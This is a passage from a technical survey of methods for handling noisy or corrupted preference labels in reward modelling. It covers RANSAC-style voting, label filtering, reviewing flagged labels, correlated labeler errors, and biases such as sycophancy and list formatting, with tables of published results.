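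Unlike RANSAC, the method also chooses which comparisons to label. It requests a label only if at least five of the 16 networks disagree with the rest about the pair. Labels on undisputed pairs cannot change the order of the candidates. By the margin formula, 500 labels on disputed pairs separate two rewards as well as 10,000 labels on random pairs of which 5% are disputed. RANSAC works with a finished dataset, so it can use only the disputed pairs already in it.

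### Results on simulated robots

Xie and colleagues replaced human labelers with a computer program that had access to the true reward, and flipped a random selection of its labels in each batch. They set γ to the actual share of false labels. For comparison, they trained reward models with a Bradley–Terry loss on all the labels. The table shows the average true reward over five runs on three tasks: swinging up a pole attached to a cart, making a two-legged figure walk, and getting a humanoid to stand up. The second column gives the score of an oracle that uses the true reward.

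| Task | Oracle | Method | 0% false | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 148.6 | Bradley–Terry | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| | | Batch cutting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Walker | 472.9 | Bradley–Terry | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| | | Batch cutting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid | 210.1 | Bradley–Terry | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
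| | | Batch cutting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

With 30% false labels, batch cutting lost 19% of its clean-data score on the cart task, while the Bradley–Terry models lost 70%. On the walking task, the losses were 9% and 38%. Batch cutting also did better on three other tasks, two with a robot hand and one with a four-legged robot, whether the labels were clean or 20% of them were false.

Some of the advantage may have other causes. The Bradley–Terry models were used in groups of three rather than 16, and on the humanoid task they already performed worse with clean labels. The runs with 20% false labels also used more data than the clean runs, for example 800 labels instead of 500 on the cart task, which probably made the decline look smaller. Most importantly, the false labels were random flips, the case in which the margin formula predicts that voting will work. The results therefore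 support the formula but do not test its main assumption.

In a separate experiment on the walking task, Xie and colleagues tested wrong values of γ with 20% false labels. Performance fell considerably when they set γ to zero but changed little when they set it to 30%. A user who does not know the true share of false labels should therefore guess high, though not so high that the threshold approaches half the votes. Xie and colleagues expect that a higher γ generally requires more labels, since each batch then eliminates fewer rewards.

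### Voting without a reward model

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) applies the same vote to diffusion policies, which are robot controllers that start with random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. It adjusts the controller directly, without a separate reward model. A label counts as a vote for a version of the controller if, relative to the original, that version has made the preferred movement more likely than the rejected one. RoDiF counts votes over the whole dataset instead of in small batches, which avoids the problem of a single unlucky batch.

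Vatsa and colleagues also state a lemma that a single corrupted label keeps the true controller out of the set with the most votes, which would count against RANSAC if it held in general. But the proof assumes that the highest possible vote means agreement with every label, which requires some controller to satisfy the false labels along with the true ones. If a false label contradicts the others, no candidate can satisfy them all, and the true one can still get the most votes. In the earlier example with four outputs and one planted label, the target scores won with five of six votes. The lemma does apply to models flexible enough to fit any set of labels, so picking the candidate with the most votes is unsafe for those models.

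The experiments covered five manipulation tasks. In one, a robot arm had to get past obstacles, and the labels favoured passing them on the left. The original controller passed on the left in 20% of its runs. After fine-tuning, this rose to 88% with clean labels, 86% with 20% of the labels flipped and 84% with 30% flipped. SimPO, another method that trains directly on preferences, reached 43%, 9% and 21% in the same three conditions. The gains were smaller on the other tasks. In block stacking, the share of runs in the preferred order rose from 26% to 52% with clean labels and to 41% with 30% flipped.

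The obstacle task is an easy case for voting. Vatsa and colleagues recorded 20 preferred and 20 rejected movements and paired every preferred movement with every rejected one, which produced 400 labels. Every label records whether left is better than right, so a reward for passing on the left and a reward for passing on the right disagree on every pair. Each movement appears in 20 comparisons, so if a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, the chance that at least half of the labels for a given movement are wrong is about 0.3%.

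On the obstacle task, the method worked when γ matched or slightly exceeded the share of flipped labels. Vatsa and colleagues report that at a γ of 0.8 the method became overly conservative and discarded valid but imperfect movements. For the three sorting, aligning and stacking tasks, they used a γ of 0.45 at every noise level. This puts the threshold at 55% of the votes, just above what an unrelated candidate would get. On a block-pushing task, they flipped up to 95% of the labels. The controller kept to the preferred behaviour until the share of flipped labels approached 45%, and switched to the opposite behaviour above 50%, as expected from the factor 1 − 2ε in the margin formula.

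## Discarding, keeping or correcting the outvoted labels

Once RANSAC has selected a candidate model, developers have to decide what to do with the labels that contradict it. The original procedure drops them and fits the final model to the consensus set. Developers could also flip these labels, give them less weight in training, or ask someone to review them.

The winner only approximates the target reward. If it ranks a pair incorrectly, a wrong label on that pair stays in the data, and a correct label looks wrong.

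### What each treatment does to the data

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons with one label each, 20% of the labels are wrong, and the winner agrees with the target reward on 90% of the pairs. If the winner's mistakes are unrelated to the labelers' mistakes, it contradicts 2,600 labels, of which 1,800 are wrong and 800 are correct. It agrees with the other 7,400, including 200 wrong ones. The table shows the share of wrong labels, by weight, after each treatment. (These are calculations from the assumptions above.)

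| Treatment of outvoted labels | Wrong labels in the whole dataset | Wrong labels on the 1,000 pairs the winner misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Keep at full weight | 20% | 20% |
| Keep at half weight | 12.6% | 33% |
| Flip | 10% | 100% |
| Drop | 2.7% | 100% |
| Correct after a perfect review | 2% | 20% |

Dropping the outvoted labels deletes all 800 correct labels on the pairs that the winner gets wrong and keeps the 200 wrong ones, even though its result in the middle column looks very good. Flipping the outvoted labels replaces them with the winner's answers, so the dataset ends up with the winner's error rate. Giving them half weight leaves more wrong labels in the data, but the correct labels still outweigh the wrong ones on the pairs that the winner gets wrong, so further training can correct the winner.

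Refitting also helps less with yes/no labels than with lines. It improves a line because the good points lie on both sides of it. But every yes/no label in the consensus set agrees with the winning model, so those labels give no evidence for reversing any of the model's answers on the remaining pairs.

Refitting without the outvoted labels also loses the information about which pairs are close. Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest labels split 55 to 45 on a pair with a score gap of 0.2, and 95 to 5 on a pair with a gap of 3. If the winning candidate is the target reward, dropping the outvoted labels makes both pairs unanimous. The Bradley–Terry loss then increases both gaps without limit, unless something else in training stops it.

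Most outvoted labels may also come from honest labelers. Suppose honest labelers have an error rate ε of 0.27, as on pairs with a score gap of 1, and a dishonest labeler supplies 5% of the labels, all of them wrong. Even a winner identical to the target reward would contradict about 3,070 of 10,000 labels, and only 500 of those (16%) would come from the dishonest labeler.

### Filters modelled on RANSAC

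Two published filters apply RANSAC's idea to labels, both in image classification. The first uses support vector machines (SVMs), the wide-margin classifiers mentioned earlier. An earlier method, RANSAC-SVM, fits SVMs to random subsets of the training data and keeps the one that fits the whole training set best. Debnath and colleagues instead use all the fitted models to judge each label:

1. Fit 1,000 SVMs, each to a random fifth of the training data.
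2. For each image, count how many of the 1,000 models contradict its label.
3. Set aside the images with more than 200 contradictions and train a model on the rest.
4. Readmit the images whose labels this model agrees with, and train the final model.

They tested both methods on photographs of 20 kinds of object. They flipped the labels of the 20% of images closest to the boundary of an SVM trained on the original data, assuming that people are most likely to mislabel these images. They measured mean average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images containing the object above the others. A single SVM trained on all the corrupted data scored 41.2, RANSAC-SVM 48.6 and the new method 62.7.

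An SVM trained on the original labels scored 72.7, so the new method recovered about two-thirds of the loss and RANSAC-SVM about a quarter. The gain over the single SVM ranged from 1 point for people to almost 40 for buses. Debnath and colleagues attribute RANSAC-SVM's weaker result to the fact that it picks a single winner and uses the corrupted labels to do so.

Filters that use large subsets work by averaging. The formula for the number of draws does not explain their success, because with a clean fraction of 0.8, a subset of 200 labels is entirely clean with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A typical subset of that size contains about 40 wrong labels, give or take six, and the 160 or so correct labels mostly outweigh them. Each model's remaining mistakes depend partly on which wrong labels were in its subset, so they tend to cancel out across many models.

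A shared bias doesn't cancel out, because every large subset contains it in roughly the same proportion as the full dataset. That proportion varies much more among small subsets, and RANSAC relies on some of them containing no corrupted labels.

*An ORSAC method for data cleaning inspired by RANSAC* (Jenkins, Goodwin and Talafha, 2024) uses neural networks and larger training sets. ORSAC, short for ordered sample consensus, makes 35 runs. Each run trains a network on 70% of the images, uses another 20% to choose the best version, and tests that version on the last 10%. The split shifts between runs so that every image gets tested. ORSAC flags an image only if the networks misclassify it in every test. At 10% per run, each image is tested only three or four times.

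Jenkins and colleagues point out that the SVM method also uses each model to check the labels it was trained on, which its predictions tend to match. Testing on unseen images avoids this weakness.

They deliberately mislabeled some of the images in three datasets: photographs of 20 mosquito species, and two standard collections of small pictures, CIFAR-10 with 10 categories and CIFAR-100 with 100. The last two columns give the accuracy of a new network before and after they removed all the flagged images.

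| Dataset | Mislabeled | Wrong labels found | Flags that were right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes | 2.5% | 97% | 54% | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Mosquitoes | 10% | 95% | 83% | 83% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 93% | 57% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 92% | 81% | 93.3% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5% | 98% | 20% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 98% | 40% | 77.3% | 76.0% |

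ORSAC found nearly all the wrong labels, but removing the flagged images did not reliably help. When 10% of the images were mislabeled, removal significantly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but significantly reduced it on CIFAR-100. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that the filter also removed unusual but correctly labeled images, which the network needed to handle variety.

CIFAR-100 is probably the best guide to preference data, because its categories are hard to tell apart. Even without added errors, the network classified only 80% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Preferences are even harder to predict. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between researchers and crowd workers at the AI company Anthropic, and about 73% among labelers at OpenAI. A filter will flag many correct labels if its models often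 misjudge them.

### Voting by reward models

Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of chatbot answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained ten reward models on the dataset, each in a different random order. For every pair, they averaged the ten score gaps between the chosen and the rejected answer. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had been trained on those labels.

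To check these votes, Wang and colleagues sorted a separate set of pairs by average gap and asked GPT-4 to judge them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54% of those with averages near zero, and 96% of the 500 with the highest.

This suggests that flipping helps only when most of the labels being flipped are wrong. If GPT-4's judgments are correct, flipping the 500 lowest-ranked labels reduces their error rate from 84% to 16%, but flipping labels near zero would slightly increase the error rate. In line with this, Wang and colleagues improved a reward model by flipping the lowest-ranked fifth of the training labels.

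They also tried label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the chosen answer below 100%. With a target of 90%, for example, training on a label stops widening the gap once the gap reaches 2.2. A target of 50% treats the pair as a tie, and a target of zero is equivalent to flipping the label.

Yeh and Li later compared 13 cleaning methods and found that removing the flagged comparisons generally worked better than flipping their labels. Flipping sometimes did harm because some of the flagged labels were correct. Flipping also cannot repair a comparison in which both answers are harmful, since neither deserves the higher score.

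The ten-model vote identifies predictions that stay the same when the training order changes, but all ten models learned from the same labels, so a bias in those labels can affect them all. Much of the evidence that label correction worked came from GPT-4. On the original validation labels, models trained without label correction did better than models trained with it. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to noise, but the original labels may also reflect human preferences that differ from GPT-4's judgments.

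### Treating bad labels as sparse outliers

Bukharin and colleagues keep every label but limit its influence. Their method, R3M, adds a correction δ to each comparison, so that the probability of a label favouring A becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + δ)))

A large correction δ makes the label probable even if the scores contradict it, so the scores do not have to change as much to fit it. Training penalises the total size of the corrections, with a strength λ that the user chooses, so most stay at zero, and a positive δ marks a suspected outlier.

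The formula for δ limits each label's pull on the score gap to at most λ. With λ = 0.7, labels that contradict gaps of 1 and 3 both pull with strength 0.7, instead of 0.73 and 0.95 in ordinary training. A planted label therefore keeps pulling however implausible it is, and enough such labels can still move the scores. This is consistent with the method's proof, which does not cover a constant share of corrupt labels.

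In simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest score gaps. At their highest setting, which works out to a quarter of the labels, ordinary training achieved 8% to 21% of the return possible with the true reward. R3M did better but still poorly, at 16% to 26%.

They also tested R3M on unmodified human labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They compared it with a filter that trains a DPO model, drops the pairs whose labels that model contradicts or supports too weakly, and trains again. The language model Claude 3 compared the trained models' answers to 800 prompts with those of the model before preference training.

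| Method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all labels | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after dropping labels | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Dropping labels helped with summaries but appears to have hurt with dialogue. R3M did better than plain DPO on both. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the small difference between the two methods on summaries may be chance.

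More recent filters also rely on agreement between labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compare each label with the model's predictions for similar texts and leave out a preset share of the labels, choosing those that fit worst. They tested this against 15 existing methods on three datasets with artificially flipped labels. All the methods had a lower mean squared error than ordinary training, and theirs had the lowest. On the HelpSteer dataset, their method reduced the error from 0.083 to 0.063.

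That comparison did not include R3M or the ten-model vote. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may fail in adversarial settings, where wrong labels can imitate the systematic patterns of clean ones.

### What a flag means

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a software library that looks for labels conflicting with a model's predictions, to decide what share of labels to leave out. The share it flagged varied widely across five public datasets.

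| Dataset | Judgement used | Source of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, 0 to 3 | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, 0 to 4 | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score, 1 to 10 | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Comparison | People | 39% |
| SHP | Comparison | People | 48% |

Pan and colleagues' model scores one answer at a time, and the analysis counts 321,600 items from HH-RLHF. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) report about half that number of pairs, 160,000, in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. Each comparison therefore seems to have become two items, with the chosen answer marked as good and the rejected one as bad, so the analysis does not establish that over a third of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong.

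This conversion can create apparent errors even when every comparison is correct. Suppose the quality of each answer is drawn independently from the same distribution. In half of the pairs, both answers are above the median or both are below it, so one of them gets a mark that does not fit its quality. These mismatched answers are 25% of the total. If answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, the share rises towards 50%.

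The rates for HH-RLHF and SHP are both within this range. Cleanlab doesn't flag every conflict, so the calculation doesn't predict Cleanlab's exact results. But it shows that a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that many comparisons are wrong. The three datasets with low rates use ratings of single answers, which suit a model that scores answers one at a time.

Other methods give very different figures for HH-RLHF. The ten-model vote contradicted about 25% of the labels, while R3M gave a positive correction to only 1.2%, compared with 10.8% for the summaries. These rates depend heavily on how strongly a model must contradict a label before the method flags it.

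Ordinary disagreement could account for all the labels that the ten-model vote contradicted. If Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agree 63% of the time, and the two groups depart from the target reward independently and equally often, each departs from it on about 25% of the pairs. At OpenAI's 73% agreement rate, each would do so on about 16%. These estimates are rough because real disagreements are not independent, but they show that a filter could flag a quarter of a dataset with no planted labels.

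Individual ratings also suggest that simple mistakes are a small part of the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical chatbot exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, where the person probably had no preference to report. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

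Another 14 were preferences that people had probably formed on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and such an answer could seem balanced or evasive. Only four cases looked like careless or confused rating. The last was a real but unsettled opinion. The sample is small and the classification is a matter of judgement, but most of these cases had no correct label to restore.

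### Hard comparisons and minority opinions

Debnath and colleagues also ran their filter on the original photographs without flipping any labels. Many of the images it flagged were hard to recognise. Removing them raised the average score from 72.7 to 73.5, but lowered it for aeroplanes, cats, cows, horses and sofas.

To remove the most ambiguous comparisons from HH-RLHF, Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on the data and dropped the pairs with the smallest score gaps. As a check, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, its judgements matched the original labels less than half the time and were unanimous for fewer than 40% of the pairs. In the fifth with the largest gaps, they matched 83% of the time.

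They then used reward models trained on the remaining pairs to fine-tune three language models. Training the reward models on these pairs instead of all the data raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 65% to 70% for the first language model, from 80% to 90% for the second and from 64% to 75% for the third. These are each model's best results, obtained with between 40% and 60% of the data.

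This supports removing near-ties, but not outvoted labels. Lin and colleagues ignored the direction of the gap, so a label that strongly contradicted the reward model stayed in the data. RANSAC would remove that label, and would keep a near-tie if its label agreed with the winning model.

Performance also generally declined when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half of the data. They believe the remaining preferences were so consistent that the reward model learned a simplified version of what people want. Yeh and Li noticed a related change in that the prompts left after cleaning tended to contain a clear instruction or a specific question. Filtering can therefore make a dataset less representative of open-ended requests.

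Minority opinions are at greater risk, because they can lose every vote on the pairs where they differ from the majority. Suppose 80% of labelers prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer short ones. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all their labels would give the detailed answer a score about 1.4 higher, equivalent to an 80% chance of being preferred. If the winning candidate scores detailed answers higher, discarding the outvoted labels removes all evidence that a fifth of the labelers disagreed.

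Removing unreliable people can have a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They measured each person's inconsistency by dividing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, by how much they varied across random prompts. The more consistent half's harm ratings averaged 13 points higher on a 100-point scale.

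They then simulated majority votes by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the majority's verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The paper's headline claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes 18.6% of the verdicts. But 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms is only 11%, so the 18.6% appears to combine both counts.

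Ghafouri and colleagues see the difference between the two groups as a sign that unreliable ratings tend to be permissive. But prompts on the same theme can differ in severity, so the measure may also count people as inconsistent for distinguishing between mild and serious requests. Removing them would then make the dataset stricter without making it more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

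### Reviewing flagged labels

One reply to these objections is that flagged images need not be deleted. Jenkins and colleagues recommend that an expert look at them before anyone removes or relabels them. Even a filter with many false alarms can then save a lot of work. In the mosquito dataset with 10% of the images mislabeled, an expert who checked the flagged 12.5% would see 95% of the wrong labels. In CIFAR-100, the expert would have to check 19% of the images to see 98% of the wrong labels.

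The cost for preference data would be moderate. A quarter of HH-RLHF is about 40,000 comparisons. Three reviews of each comparison would cost $60,000 at 50 cents per judgement, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in an example.

A reviewer may not be able to establish the correct preference label the way an entomologist can determine a mosquito's species, because the review is mostly another preference. If each of three reviewers independently departs from the target reward 5% of the time, as on a pair with a score gap of 3, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. On a pair with a gap of 0.2, each reviewer departs from it 45% of the time, and the majority is still wrong about 43% of the time. Review can therefore correct mistakes and planted labels on clear pairs, but it does little to settle close ones. When reviewers are split, developers could record a near-tie instead of choosing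 a side.

When asked the same question again, a labeler who was guessing will often change the answer, while one with an unusual but stable taste will usually repeat it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Repetition wouldn't expose a labeler who lies consistently.

If independent reviewers uphold most of the outvoted labels on clear pairs, the winning reward is probably wrong about those pairs. To find wrong labels that agree with the winning reward, developers would also have to review a random sample of the labels that the filter did not flag.

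## When errors are correlated without a plan

RANSAC recovers the target reward only if it draws at least one clean subset and the candidate from that subset wins the vote. Correlated errors affect these two steps differently.

The formula for the number of draws treats errors as independent, but it also works for correlated errors if we know how many labels are clean. If 8,000 of 10,000 labels are clean, ten labels picked at random are all clean with a probability of about 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. Because the algorithm picks its subsets at random, this probability is the same whether the 2,000 wrong labels came from one misinformed team or from 2,000 separate mistakes. We write W for the clean fraction actually present in the data and w for the fraction expected on average.

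Correlation makes W harder to predict. Two errors have a correlation of 0 if knowing whether one label is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is, and a correlation of 1 if the two labels are always right or wrong together. With independent errors and w = 0.8, a batch of 1,000 labels typically has a W within about 0.013 of 0.8. If each pair of errors in the batch has a correlation of 0.1, the typical deviation is ten times as large, about 0.13.

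### Uneven batches

Suppose a vendor delivers five equal batches and the developers run RANSAC on each one separately. In four batches, 95% of the labels are clean. In the fifth, only 20% are, so the average is 80%. For subsets of ten labels and an average of 80%, the formula promised a 99% chance of success with 41 draws. (The figures below are calculations for this invented example.)

| | Each good batch | The bad batch |
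|---|---|---|
| Clean fraction W | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Chance that ten labels are all clean | 60% | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance of a clean subset in 41 draws | over 99.99% | 1 in 240,000 |
| Chance of an all-wrong subset in 41 draws | almost zero | 99% |

RANSAC succeeds on the four good batches and fails on the bad one, so its success rate is about 80%.

Carelessness can't explain a clean fraction of 0.20, because a labeler who clicks at random is right half the time. A fraction that low needs a common cause, such as a team that thought it should mark the worse output. Finding a clean subset in that batch with 99% probability would take about 45 million draws, and the method would still reject the target reward, because the target agrees with only 20% of the batch's labels, while a reward that reverses it on every pair agrees with 80%.

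Pooling the batches before the vote helps if they cover similar prompts, since the target reward then gets 80% of all votes and the reversed reward 20%. But it doesn't help if the bad batch contains all the medical questions, because a reward that reverses the target only on those questions would get 92% of the votes, 12 points more than the target.

Label quality can vary this way without anyone noticing. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three native speakers label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. Overall agreement was still 76, which counts as excellent by the usual convention.

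Agreement was 98 for tweets that all three people labeled within a minute of each other and 65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that university deadlines disrupted the later batches. The near-perfect agreement among people working at the same time may also mean that they conferred, although they couldn't see one another's labels. The study measures agreement on sentiment, not the accuracy of preference labels, so it supports only the general point that an average can hide a bad batch.

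### How much correlated votes are worth

The margin formula for the vote assumed independent errors. If a labeler judges b disputed pairs and the errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the number of errors varies more than it would by independent chance. Its variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (b − 1)ρ. M labels on disputed pairs therefore carry about as much information as

M / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

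independent labels. The table applies this to 500 disputed labels with ρ = 0.1 and an honest error rate of 0.4. The last column puts the effective number into the earlier bound on the chance that the target reward fails to win.

| Labelers | Labels from each | Effective number of labels | Bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 5 | 357 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 50 | 85 | 0.18 |
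| 1 | 500 | 10 | 0.82 |

The last column is a heuristic, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent labels and may not hold after this substitution. A normal approximation gives an actual chance of failure of about 3% for ten labelers, compared with 0.0004% for 500 independent labels.

More labels from the same people soon add little information. If each labeler's own errors have a correlation of 0.1, ten labelers can never provide more information than 100 independent labels, however many pairs they judge. The same kind of limit applies to any group with a common source of error, such as everyone who works for one vendor or from one instruction sheet. Such a group can produce a much larger share of the labels than one person does.

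The effective number measures only how widely errors scatter around their average rate. An error that most labelers share raises that average, so it doesn't average out. If the error is specific to the people hired, a broader pool could outvote it. But if nearly all honest labelers share it, it is by definition part of the target reward. Developers may still consider it a mistake, but they need evidence from outside the labels to support that judgment.

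Asking labelers the same question more than once can reveal part of the correlation. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that lasting differences between labelers account exactly for the gap between how often two labelers disagree about a pair and how often one labeler gives two different answers to it. If these rates are 35% and 15%, the 20-point gap comes from lasting differences. Those differences could reflect taste or a misread guideline. Neither rate can reveal an error that everyone shares.

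### Drawing by labeler

Clustered errors can also make clean subsets easier to find. Suppose 80% of labelers are always right and the rest are unreliable. If RANSAC draws each subset from the work of a single labeler, the subset has about an 80% chance of being clean, whatever its size. Three draws give a 99% chance of at least one clean subset. Drawing subsets of 50 labels from the whole dataset would take about 320,000 draws to reach the same chance.

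Real labelers also make honest errors. If the reliable 80% are right 95% of the time, a subset of 50 labels from one person is clean about 6% of the time, and success takes 73 draws. If they are right only 73% of the time, as on pairs with a score gap of 1, the chance falls to about one in ten million. Drawing by labeler therefore avoids the extra draws caused by unreliable people but not those caused by close comparisons.

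The vote should still include everyone's labels, because a confused labeler can supply a consistent subset, and the resulting candidate loses only if other people's labels contradict it. The same method works for batches. In the earlier example, drawing each subset from one randomly chosen batch and voting across all five would take eight draws instead of 41, if the batches cover similar prompts.

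Drawing subsets by labeler requires labeler identities and enough labels from each person. Labelers in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 collection average roughly 20 to 30 labels each, which is enough for subsets of ten but not 50. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for datasets in which different groups of people had judged the same items and reports that HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia collection, contains no labeler identities.

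### Errors that depend on the content

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the labeler and the circumstances of the session. Circumstances can produce a batch of bad labels, and lasting tendencies make one person's errors correlated. Difficulty correlates errors across people, because everyone who sees a confusing pair is more likely to get it wrong. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), for instance, crowd workers who categorized texts disagreed more on the texts that language models or other people had also disagreed on.

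Difficulty alone pushes the error rate towards one half, which weakens the vote but does not reverse it. The vote reverses only if errors favour one kind of answer, such as answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters favour answers that affirm the user's stance, the learned reward will also favour agreement.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured this lean in three collections of human preferences, using a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user's claims. The last column is calculated from their figures and excludes pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable.

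| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Agreeing with a user who is right is usually appropriate, so much of this is not error. Invalid claims about moral or personal matters are more revealing. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on answers, voters preferred the more agreeable answer to such claims 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, so it must have won at least 62% of the pairs in which the two differed in agreeableness. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study diverse values, people preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often.

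If the less agreeable answer to an invalid claim is the better one, most of those Chatbot Arena votes are wrong, and RANSAC would select a reward that favors flattering people who make invalid claims. The study does not rule out that the agreeable answers were better in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the difference between datasets to who the labelers were and what they were asked to do. *ELEPHANT* (2025) also found a limited effect in 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language but did not differ on two other measures of flattery.

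Labels also lean one way on format. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons used to train several reward models. When only one answer had list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward based only on list formatting would get that share of the votes on these pairs, well above the 50% expected from an unrelated reward. But people may really prefer lists. When the researchers rewrote answers to change little except the format, people favoured lists about as often as the reward models did.

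Groups of labelers may also have different standards. Jha used a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts had judged each pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the members of each group agreed with each other, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Different standards may not be the cause, because the rate would be about the same if all four people made independent errors 18% of the time.

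Jha also found that the groups disagreed no more often when the two models that wrote the answers were close in overall quality. This is only weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model's prediction that errors are more common when two answers are close in quality, because a strong and a weak model can still give equally good answers to a particular prompt.

### Simulations of content-dependent noise

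Xu, Ye and colleagues (*When Human Preferences Flip*, 2025) assume that a labeler first forms a preference as in the Bradley–Terry model, and that an outside influence then flips the label with a probability that depends on the pair of answers. Their method estimates this probability from the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is to a language model, and the gap between the scores the model gives them. It simultaneously trains the language model with a modified form of DPO.

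To test it, they generated a flipping rule from such features and adjusted it to flip between 10% and 40% of the training labels. They limited their method to the length features so that it could not match the rule exactly. The table shows how often a small language model then agreed with unflipped test labels from two datasets.

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, plain DPO | UltraFeedback, new method | HH_Golden, plain DPO | HH_Golden, new method |
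|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

The best of four other methods reached 54.1% and 62.0% when 40% of the labels were flipped. But the rule flipped every pair above a threshold, which makes the errors unusually regular and easy to learn. On the original UltraFeedback labels, the new method increased accuracy, but its answers won no more often than plain DPO's (66.9% against 67.0%).

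Labels alone also can't always distinguish what people prefer from how often their labels are flipped. If 74% of the labels on some kind of pair favour A, perhaps 80% of people prefer A and 10% of labels flip, or perhaps 20% prefer A and 90% flip. Both explanations predict exactly 74%. Xu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the right preferences if its estimates of the flips are accurate, and learns the flips if its preferences are accurate, but in practice it has to learn both from the same labels.

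These flips are less dangerous for RANSAC with a simple reward than for a neural network. A linear reward for accuracy and brevity can't reverse its preferences only on long pairs, so no candidate can fully fit the rule. But it can easily reproduce a bias towards longer answers by giving brevity a negative weight.

Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, study biases of this kind. They treat a dataset as a mixture of labels that follow the target preference and labels that follow a bias, such as a liking for length. To RANSAC, the bias is a rival reward with its own supporters. Suppose 30% of labels simply favour the longer answer and 27% of the others are wrong. On pairs where the longer answer is worse, 49% of all labels are then wrong, and the target reward barely wins. If the biased share rises to 50%, so does the share of wrong labels, to 64%, and the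 target reward loses. (These are calculations from the mixture model.)

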